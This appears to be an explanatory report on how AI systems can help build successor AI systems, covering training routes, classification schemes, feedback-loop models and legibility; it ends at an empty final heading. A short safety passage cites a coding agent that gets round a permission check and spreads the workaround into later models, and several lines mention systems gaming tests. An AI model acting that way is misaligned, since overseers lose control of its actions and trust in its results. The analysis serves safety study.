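# Routes by which AI systems could improve future AI systems

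## How an AI model is built, and where another AI can help

AI systems now help build other AI systems. They write programs that train new models, produce and grade the text those models learn from, and help engineers design the chips the models run on. When a better AI system does work that leads to a still better one, the result is a feedback loop. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if the loop continues and each improved system increases the capacity for further improvement. How far such a loop could go matters for safety, because capabilities might grow faster than people can test and control them.

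An AI system can contribute to future AI systems by six routes. It can help with training code, training data and grading, architectures and learning algorithms, scaffolds and tools (the software around a model), and computing hardware. Finally, it can train a successor directly, by itself running the process of making the later model.

In 1965, long before any AI system could help build another, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first step is hard to fault, but an explosion also requires each round of improvement to add to the designers' ability faster than further improvements become harder to find. Good's machine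 also starts out better than people at every intellectual activity, whereas present systems are very good at some parts of AI development and weak at others. Following one model from the first experiments to daily use is the easiest way to see which parts those are.

### Experiments, code and data

The leading laboratories keep most details of how they build their models secret. But the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the data, code and training logs for K2-Horizon, a family of six models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the whole process. The largest of the six serves as the example here.

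Like other language models, the K2 flagship is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. It has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes. The architecture is the plan for how many layers of arithmetic there are and how they connect. This model has 61 layers, most of which contain 192 small subnetworks, or "experts". In each of those layers, the network picks eight experts for each piece of text, and one more is always on, so it uses only about 24 billion weights per piece.

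A full training run costs too much to repeat, so the team used small experiments to make its main choices. One choice was the batch size, which is how much text the network processes between updates to its weights. The team had planned a batch of about 67 million tokens (words or fragments of words), close to that of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model. It tested scaled-down batches on three small networks and found that halving them lowered the error on the training text by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On new text, the error fell by at most 1.1 percent, and one network did slightly worse. The team halved the batch. Much AI research works this way, with researchers running a small experiment, getting a noisy result and then making a judgment call. An earlier model can propose and run such experiments, and suggest new architectures or learning algorithms to test.

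The next step is to write the training code, which splits the network across many processors, feeds in the text, saves the weights at intervals and restarts the job after a failure. An earlier model can write this code, debug it and make it faster. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a small open model from China with 7.4 billion weights, reports giving such work to agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line. The agents measured how data moved through the storage system and changed the training code to suit, and the paper reports that training sped up substantially.

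The K2 training corpus mixes web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. About 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic, meaning that software pipelines built around language models generated or rewrote the text. An earlier model can therefore supply training text for a later one, and it can also clean text from other sources. The ZGCM agents wrote filtering scripts, ran them, compared the resulting statistics with the researchers' requirements and revised the scripts until the statistics met those requirements.

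### Pretraining and effective compute

Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. The network predicts the next token in a text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. The K2 flagship went through 450,000 such rounds on 15.1 trillion tokens. The result is commonly called a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). During pretraining, an earlier model can monitor the logs and diagnose failures as they occur.

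Compute, the arithmetic that training consumes, takes up much of the budget. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per active weight per token, which for the K2 flagship comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. But two teams with equal numbers of chips can get very different models out of them. Effective compute captures this: it is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The ZGCM team estimated how much faster its recipe reached a given error than a standard recipe for a model of the same size:

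1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2

The factor of 1.4 came from an architecture that lets most layers look only at nearby text, the 1.5 from arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, the 1.8 from a different learning algorithm, and the 1.1 from a change in where the network rescales its signals. Together, these gains let the team's chips do the work of about four times as many for this purpose. The combined figure of 4.2 is rough, because multiplying the factors assumes that the gains do not overlap, and the last factor rests on exploratory evidence. Software matters so much to the feedback loop because an AI system that finds a better algorithm adds to effective compute without anyone building a chip.

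Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the final shaping of the model. For the K2 flagship, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and extended the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Mid-training also affects how well later reinforcement learning works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models. It attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which had been rich in worked reasoning, so the base model already had habits of self-correction to reinforce. A contribution from an earlier model can therefore show no benefit until a later stage, which makes its value harder to measure.

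### Post-training

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so, using two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

For mathematics or code, a program can often score the model's output by checking the answer. No such check exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs. The first model then learns to produce outputs that score higher. At this stage, an earlier model can write the demonstrations, invent the practice tasks and do the grading.

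The K2 team made five copies of its flagship and trained each by reinforcement learning in one domain: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions while declining to answer when it should. It then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes and closed the remaining gaps with another round of fine-tuning. All of this took 13.3 days of training time. Because post-training is short and its results are quick to test, it is also a natural starting point for the sixth route, in which an AI agent receives a base model, compute and a target, and runs the stage itself.

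In practice the stages often repeat. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the resulting model, and returned to reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next. Making a single model therefore already involves a small version of the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) deliberately does not sort laboratory work by training stage, partly because real training is much messier than the two-part split suggests.

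### Evaluation, scaffolds and chips

Developers evaluate a model throughout this process and use the results to choose what to change next. The ZGCM team built a set of 2,503 short tests that takes two to three minutes to run, fast enough to compare many experimental versions. Language models helped write the tests, and a separate model grades the answers that no fixed rule can check. Researchers define what each test should measure and approve the test. Earlier models thus help evaluate the next one, and if they do this badly, they can lead the team to make the wrong changes.

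A finished model only turns input into output. To repair a large program, it needs other software to show it the files, run its commands, return the results and keep notes. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a workflow without changing its weights. The fit between model and harness matters, and when the K2 team tested its merged model, unfamiliar harness formats were among the gaps it found. Because a scaffold is ordinary code and text, an earlier model or the model using it can rewrite it.

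Finally, the model has to run on chips for its users. Each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, depends on a kernel, a low-level program that carries it out on a particular kind of chip. An earlier model can write faster kernels and help design the chips themselves. Generating output more efficiently also makes training more efficient, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce enormous numbers of attempts. The K2 team built an add-on that drafts several tokens at once, which produces text up to 2.2 times faster with no loss of quality.

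### Three meanings of self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things. Arguments about it often go wrong because one person means a program that rewrites itself while another means a tool that helps programmers.

Self-modification is the oldest of these meanings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Good to the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Nothing like this exists for a large language model, whose abilities lie in billions of weights that neither people nor the model can read as a program. The nearest thing is an agent that edits its own scaffold. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes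 STOP, which improves the scaffold while the language model inside stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also in the survey, tests changes to itself instead of proving that they are beneficial, and keeps an archive of the variants.

In successor-building, one model makes a different one. If GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch, GPT-5 would remain unchanged. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The "self" then refers to the process rather than to a single model. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point, that the word is purely structural.

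Assistance means that engineers stay in charge and AI makes them faster. Some people count this as AI improving AI. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found definitions ranging from any feedback at all between a model's capabilities and later improvements to fully autonomous growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A coding tool that saves every engineer an hour a day fails this test if it never gets better, but passes if the saved hours go into building a better version that saves more time.

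Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that it changes the forecast. A program that understood its own workings could find a weakness, such as a small working memory, and fix it directly, so it would improve quickly. It would probably also know how its goals are stored and could protect them. An AI that does research and trains successors has neither advantage. It may notice that a model's memory is poor without knowing how to improve it, so it must experiment much as people do, and each new generation may drift further from the original goals. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially.

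An online discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, draws a similar line between "easy" successor-building and "hard" self-modification. Its opening post claims that self-modification carries no danger of misaligned goals, which is true only because the post defines self-modification as a change that leaves memories and goals intact. A real system would have to ensure that they stay intact. One reply calls the distinction a continuum, and the stages of development support this view. An agent can make the same repair to training code whether an engineer or another agent requests it, but the second case involves fewer human steps.

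### Where things stand at the end of 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still choose what the code is for. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

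The same division appears at a much smaller developer. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated how autonomously their AI agents worked on eleven kinds of task. The scale ran from level 1, where the AI helps with single steps, to level 5, where it also sets the research goals. The team settled on level 4 for running experiments and for deployment, and on level 2 for designing architectures and learning algorithms. The ratings are the contributors' impressions of their own workflow, so small differences mean little, but no contributor rated either design task above level 3.

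## Ways of classifying the routes

The ZGCM ratings classify work by the kind of task and by how much freedom the AI has in doing it. Published schemes for sorting AI's contributions to AI development differ in similar ways. Some classify by what the AI improves, others by which research work it does or how much it decides for itself. Because the criteria differ, the same piece of work can look like a milestone in one scheme and a routine convenience in another.

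### By what the AI improves

The coarsest scheme sorts the routes by input. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data, post-training methods and anything else that does not involve more or better chips. The central example is a leading laboratory that has automated all its research and engineering. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, robots increase the number of chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

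This division helps answer how much of the economy AI must take over before it can drive its own progress. A software loop could run inside a single company, while automating chip production would need capable robots in mines and on building sites. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software first, partly because software changes take effect soonest and partly because laboratories can record their own work as training data. Much chip expertise, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice in companies that do not build AI models. The scheme is too coarse for comparing contributions within a laboratory, because writing training code, inventing a learning algorithm and grading answers all count as software.

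Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, divide the software side more finely. They surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by the object of improvement:

- 393 papers concern a system's behavior in deployment, for example revising an answer or rewriting a scaffold.
- 340 concern training on data or rewards that the system itself generates.
- 318 concern the evaluator, meaning whatever decides which outputs count as better.
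- 139 concern the research process, with AI proposing hypotheses and running experiments.

The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The evaluator has its own category because everything else depends on it. A system that trains on its own answers gets better only if something can pick out the good ones.

The other axis is closure, or how far the process runs without people. A person may review every change, audit the outcomes while an automatic signal does the scoring, or not be involved at all. Nearly all the papers belong in the middle group. Almost no papers fall in the cell that matters most for safety, where a system rewrites its own evaluator with nobody checking and so has no fixed standard to improve against. These counts reflect academic research rather than AI development as a whole, since the leading laboratories publish only part of what they do. The sorting also relied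 mostly on keyword rules, with corrections by one person, and chip design has no obvious place in the scheme.

*From AGI to ASI* classifies the routes by the mechanism that carries an improvement forward, using names from human evolution. "Genetic" improvement works through code and designs, including learning algorithms, chip layouts and robot bodies. "Memetic" improvement, the counterpart of human culture, works through data, meaning any stored product of thinking that saves effort later, such as a proof, a simulator, a software tool or a page of notes. Code and designs set what a system could achieve with ideal data, and its actual data determines how much of that it achieves. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman play in chess and Go with a fixed design by learning from data it had produced itself.

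The remaining mechanism is "cooperative". Agents specialize, which frees resources for more agents and further specialization. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however good his library. How much this matters for AI is unclear, because today's agent teams often gain from working in parallel, and their "specialists" may be one general model with different instructions.

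### By the work done and the freedom to do it

Epoch AI started from the researcher's job instead. Its task list, named after the US government's O\*NET database of occupations, divides AI research into six phases, which the website Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The phases resemble the areas of work that researchers described in an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They contain more than sixty tasks, and Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch split a task if two parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

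That makes the list useful for finding the steps humans still do, especially those that call for judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. It is less useful for tracing what the work improves, since writing code for a data experiment and writing code for an architecture experiment count as the same task. Epoch also concedes that AI may advance in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would not cover them.

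In *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), Duan and 34 other Chinese researchers proposed a five-level ladder based only on autonomy. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it controls what it learns next, at Level 4 it controls how it adapts after deployment, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

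Duan and colleagues placed 491 existing papers on this ladder, with 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The ladder measures what a system controls, not how well it uses that control. A small program that rewrites its own search procedure could therefore reach Level 5 even if it gains nothing from the rewriting. Duan and colleagues account for this by distinguishing structural from effective recursion, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Their Level 5 also allows people to set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases.

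The same level number means different things on different scales, so a claim that a system has "reached Level 5" is ambiguous without the name of the scale. Level 5 in *ZGCM-1* requires the AI to choose the research objectives, which Duan's Level 5 does not. Epoch's 5 applies to a single task, which might be as small as watching a training run for errors.

### The six routes

The six-route scheme goes by the job that a contribution does in making or running a later model, whatever the contribution is made of.

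1. Training code runs the experiments and the training, but does not determine what the model learns.
2. Training data and grading supply what the model learns from: texts, demonstrations, practice tasks, and scores for its attempts.
3. Architectures and learning algorithms are the plan of the network and the rule that adjusts its weights.
4. Scaffolds and tools change what a model can do while its weights stay the same.
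5. Computing hardware covers whatever lets the machines do more arithmetic per second or per dollar, from kernels to data centers and chips.
6. In the direct training of successors, an AI agent takes charge of a whole stage of development, or all of it, and chooses for itself which of the other routes to use.

Separating the routes is useful mainly because AI is better at the work involved in some than in others. Forethought's single software loop, for example, would group running experiments with designing architectures, although their ZGCM ratings differ. Separating the routes also distinguishes contributions that people test in different ways. An engineer can time a kernel, but needs training runs to find out whether a new architecture helps.

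As a result, the scheme fits some cases poorly. Direct training of successors is a degree of control rather than a separate route, so it overlaps with everything else on the list. The hardware route groups a kernel, which is a page of code, with a chip factory, while Forethought separates software, chip design and chip production. Grading shares a route with data, although Chen, Wang and Qu have good reasons for treating the evaluator separately. Cooperation is only partly covered, because the instructions that coordinate a team of agents count as a scaffold, but a population of specialists that grows on its own savings doesn't fit any route. The route also doesn't specify who checks the work, so a claim about self-improvement needs both a route and a degree of closure.

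### Three borderline cases

Some contributions fall on a boundary in one scheme and well inside a category in another. Applying the definitions above to three awkward cases gives these results:

| Contribution | By input | By object improved | By mechanism | By route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI writes a faster kernel | Software | Research process | Code and designs | Computing hardware |
| An agent writes a reinforcement learning environment | Software | Training, or the evaluator | Data | Training data and grading |
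| An agent improves its scaffold | Software | Deployment behavior | Code or data | Scaffolds and tools |
| A new model trains on that agent's successful runs | Software | Training | Data | Training data and grading |

A kernel is code, and Forethought's definition classes it as software because the chip does not change. The six-route scheme classes it as hardware because a kernel normally changes only how fast a chip runs the model's mathematics, not the mathematics itself. An account from Anthropic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, gives some support to both, since it describes programming work that increased the supply of usable hardware. When Anthropic first tried chips from the manufacturer AMD, Claude wrote or adapted almost all the kernels and was running on the new chips within three days. Earlier chip platforms had taken dozens of engineers months. Forethought's classification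 is better for forecasting how quickly a feedback loop could run, because a new kernel does not require a factory. The boundary is also less clear when a kernel uses shorter, less precise numbers, as that can affect what the model learns.

A reinforcement learning environment is a program that sets tasks, responds to the model's actions and scores the results. An agent that writes one is writing code, but the environment belongs with training data and grading because the later model gets experience and scores from it. *From AGI to ASI* also files simulators under data. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly classifies robot components by where they are used. A library of skills that the robot calls on during a task is part of the working system, whereas code that scores practice attempts belongs to the improvement procedure. Classifying by use also means that an agent that speeds up the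 program for running thousands of environments at once has contributed training code, even if that program is in the same folder as an environment.

The scaffold case is easier to classify as two events than as one. Suppose an agent edits its scaffold and solves more problems, and a laboratory later trains a new model on records of the successful runs. The edit helped immediately without changing the agent's weights. The training then moved some of the benefit into the new model's weights, where it would remain even if someone discarded the scaffold. Each contribution needs its own entry because they came by different routes.

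Tracking how one change leads to another matters for safety. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If the agent stores the workaround as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it, later workflows will repeat it, and a model trained on those workflows may learn it. Deleting the skill would then no longer remove the behavior. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their grid cannot record that such episodes belong to one continuous history, and the six routes have the same limitation.

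### Where tooling ends and recursion begins

In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its code. In Epoch's terms this is heavy automation of one phase of research, and much of the code falls under training code in the six-route scheme. People disagree about whether this is recursive self-improvement. Yang, a researcher who spoke to Der Spiegel (2026), thinks it is not, because people still decide which part of the code to improve and have to check the results line by line. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also applies a strict standard. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), Toner says that laboratories are using AI for as much as they can, whereas the classic definition requires that no humans be needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses an easier test, which is whether one cycle's improvements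 add to the capacity for the next. Code that goes into a better coding model could pass this test even with many people still involved.

Other definitions are far broader. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, count any system that modifies itself, keeps the change, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for further changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that people who build software agents now use the term for loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model itself stays unchanged. An agent that keeps reorganizing its own notes can therefore qualify under a broad definition, while automating most programming at a leading laboratory does not qualify under a strict one, which is odd if the concern is how fast AI could advance.

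Gong and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between changes that vanish when the task ends, changes that persist into later tasks, and changes that alter the procedure for producing and selecting future changes. They call only the last of these recursive development. A coding agent that edits its own program has made a persistent change, but the edit counts as recursive development only if it affects how the agent makes or chooses later edits.

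Few studies properly test whether the improvement procedure itself got better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 26 of the 90 claim that the improvement procedure got better. Of those, 23 report some relevant comparison, but only four compare the results of an earlier and a later version of the procedure using the same starting system and the same budget. Without that control, a later round may do well simply because it began with a better system. Most of this literature therefore offers evidence that the systems improved, but little evidence that the procedures for improving them did.

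How a route is classified could come to determine legal duties. *When AI Starts Building Itself* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, proposes five regulatory classes. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits, while full recursive self-improvement without supervision would in principle be illegal. An agent that tunes kernels towards a fixed target would need isolation and logs. If it began to form its own hypotheses and modify structures, it would move up a class and face compulsory outside testing and limits on its resources. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, instead proposes identifying the research activities that pose severe risks and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere once those activities pass a threshold.

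The laboratories' own thresholds depend more on the scale and speed of automation than on the form of the loop. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI treats fully automated AI research as critical, and one sign of it would be sustained progress between model generations in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A rule based on Duan's ladder could apply to a student project that rewrites its own search procedure but not to a laboratory that had doubled its speed with Level 1 tools.

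## Speed, gain and legibility of a feedback loop

OpenAI would take a fivefold speed-up in progress as a sign of fully automated research, but this measures only pace. Forecasts also depend on how much each cycle of the feedback loop adds, and oversight depends on whether people can follow what changed. This section uses five terms to distinguish these properties.

- Cycle time is the time from an AI's contribution to the point where the improved system can contribute in its turn. It includes any training, testing, manufacturing and approval in between.
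- Gain is the size of the improvement that one pass round the loop produces, for example 10 percent more effective compute.
- Recursive gain is the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about in the next cycle.
- Closure is the degree to which the loop runs without a human step.
- Legibility is how far a person can read a change, understand why it works and predict its effects.

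A feedback loop can score high on one of these properties and low on another. Robots that built a chip factory without human help would form a fully closed loop, but a slow one. When an engineer pastes a model's suggested instructions back into its scaffold, the loop includes a human step but takes only a minute. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not yet fully closed the loop for the whole development process.

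### A slow loop can contribute more

Suppose one AI system rewrites kernels and raises computing per dollar by 1 percent every month, while another helps design chips that double computing per dollar every two years. The kernel gains compound to almost 13 percent a year and the chip gains average about 41 percent a year, so the loop with the longer cycle contributes far more. But the kernel work is ahead for the first 23 months, because no new chip has arrived.

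Neither loop has to be recursive. If the cheaper computing only lowers customers' bills, the gain may be large but does nothing to improve future AI systems.

An improvement to one step also looks smaller when measured across the whole system. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total compute needed falls by just under half, so effective compute only about doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress stalls until AI starts to improve the other step as well. Some steps also have little room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

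### How one improvement leads to more

Suppose that one unit of improvement brings k further units in the next cycle, that those bring k × k in the cycle after, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the total is two units, with 0.9 it is ten, and with 0.95 it is twenty. At k = 1 every cycle adds another unit, and above 1 every cycle adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit as long as k stays at 1 or above.

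The cycle time then determines when the improvement arrives. With k = 0.9, nine of the ten units have arrived after 21 cycles, which takes about 5 years with a three-month cycle and 42 years with a two-year cycle. When k is close to 1, a loop's eventual yield is hard to predict early on. After four three-month cycles, a loop with k = 0.95 has produced 4.5 units and one with k = 1.05 has produced 5.5. The first will level off at 20 units while the second will keep growing, but a year of noisy measurements might not distinguish them.

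Real laboratories do not know their k. Researchers at METR think that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and give each one an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. The threshold is again 1, but here it separates slowing progress from accelerating progress when staff and compute stay fixed.

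Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would pass that threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Two Claude models released over the period are 16 points apart, so this is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, so an average over the whole period could miss a recent increase.

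### How long a cycle takes

Some delays come from physics and manufacturing rather than from a shortage of ideas. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates the delays for its three loops. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the cycle time "generation time" and adds an example at each extreme.

| Contribution | Delay before it can feed back |
|---|---|
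| A redesigned scaffold | Seconds |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Days |
| Training a new frontier model | About 3 months |
| Better chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print a stock of chips |
| More chip factories | Years |
| A successor to today's most advanced lithography, which prints the patterns on chips | Decades |

Delays vary a good deal within the rows. Factories can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, while an improvement to ASML's lithography machines has no effect until the new machines are built and installed. The delays also exclude the time spent on research. A frontier training run took about three months in early 2025, but developers released frontier models one to two years apart.

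Retraining can slow a software feedback loop, because a better algorithm does little for the AI systems doing the research until someone trains a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that retraining makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer. Leaving retraining aside, its median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the whole cycle, a developer must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one further doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter. The pace then doubles after about six doublings instead of five.

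A spreadsheet model in the same research note gives a much longer delay. Capability in that model becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. The delay is longer mainly because the spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. With 30-day runs, retraining only about doubles the time. The note is explicitly rough, but both calculations suggest that retraining slows the loop without stopping it.

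If cycles cannot be shorter than some fixed minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each cycle adds. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Forethought points out that this works only because the cycle time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be fast when the cycle time is fixed, since doubling every month multiplies capability by 4,096 in a year.

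Doubling time hides this limit because it combines cycle time with gain per cycle. A one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. The paper therefore suggests requiring laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also predicts that the shortest loops will run out of improvements soon, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while its model stays the same may improve somewhat, but it will probably not take off.

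### The recursive criticality model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines feedback, difficulty and delay in one model. It starts with recursive gain, a, which is how much a unit of extra capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got lost on the way. Some of it does get lost. An AI's idea may fail its tests, wait for computing time or never make it into the next model, so only a share, χ, survives the pipeline. Meanwhile research gets harder at a rate σ as capability rises. The result is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

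R = χa / σ

Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It reaches the harder problems sooner, which shrinks the lead. After a delay, τ, its better AI also speeds up its research, which adds to the lead. The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. R has the same threshold as k in the earlier example, but Burtsev's a is only one component of R.

In the basic model, more staff or more chips would multiply both effects equally, so they would speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop amplifies itself. The delay τ limits how quickly amplification can happen, because the lead can grow by a factor of at most R per delay, which is a rate of ln R / τ. With R = 1.5, the lead can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year if the delay is six months, and about 1.2 a year if it is two years.

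Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it does not measure whether the loop runs without people. A laboratory with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they evaluate and integrate AI work efficiently, though human review can still become the bottleneck as the volume of AI work grows. A fully autonomous workflow has a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

The model's main scenarios assume that the current research paradigm has a ceiling at capability 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. With a = 3, half the gain survives at the start and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. A fifth of the way to the ceiling, 88 percent of the gain survives and σ is only 2.5, so R is about 1.06. At AGI, nearly all of the gain survives, but σ is 4 and R is again near 0.75. The loop therefore amplifies itself for a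 while, then stops without any intervention.

| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even the loop with a = 0.5, which never comes near the threshold of 1, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The dates deserve little weight, because the 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured a, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behavior. Comparing the rows is more useful, and shows that stronger feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one.

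The value of R also depends on where one draws the boundary of the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each also receives a normalized feedback of 0.4 from the other's improvements, through papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1, so the combined loop sustains itself, although a regulator who examined either laboratory alone would find a loop that fades.

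### Reading, explaining and predicting a change

Legibility covers three questions. Can a person read the change? Can a person explain why it works? And can a person predict its effect on the successor? Suppose an AI agent edits one line in the settings of Adam, a common learning algorithm:

`beta2 = 0.999` becomes `beta2 = 0.95`

Anyone can read the edited line, and a specialist can explain it. The setting controls how many past steps the algorithm uses to estimate the usual size of its corrections, roughly 1,000 before the edit and 20 after it, so training adapts sooner when conditions change. But even with that explanation, no one can tell whether the successor will be better at chemistry, or more inclined to cheat on its tests, without training it.

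A person who opened the K2 flagship's weights file would find only numbers, and nobody can explain in full how those numbers produce a given answer. Yet a developer can often predict roughly how capable a larger model will be, because benchmark scores have followed training compute closely across many orders of magnitude. Such predictions cover only average ability, so a developer can't use them to foresee a particular bad habit.

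A readable change can create false confidence. Model-written training text, for example, can look harmless but pass on traits no reader can see in it. A deeper change is also not necessarily harder to read. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-modifications into four layers: prompts, memory, weights and, deepest, scaffold code. A person can read scaffold code more easily than weights. The paper also proves, in a formal setting, that no general procedure can decide for every possible self-modification whether it is an improvement. Particular changes can still be predictable, but current models are poor judges of how useful their own modifications will be.

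In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) models AI progress and divides prediction into "transfer", the share of a small experiment's gain that shows up in measurements at full scale, and "validity", how well those measurements reflect real value. Laboratories can learn about transfer by scaling up and checking. Validity is harder to supervise, because a system may do well on a test by gaming it. If AI's judgment of validity improves as fast as its judgment of transfer, AI outperforms the top human experts in June 2027 in the model. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029. Both dates rest on one person's assumptions, but the 20-month gap shows how much the pace of AI progress can depend on judging validity, the part of research that is hardest to check.

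### Whether faster loops must be less legible

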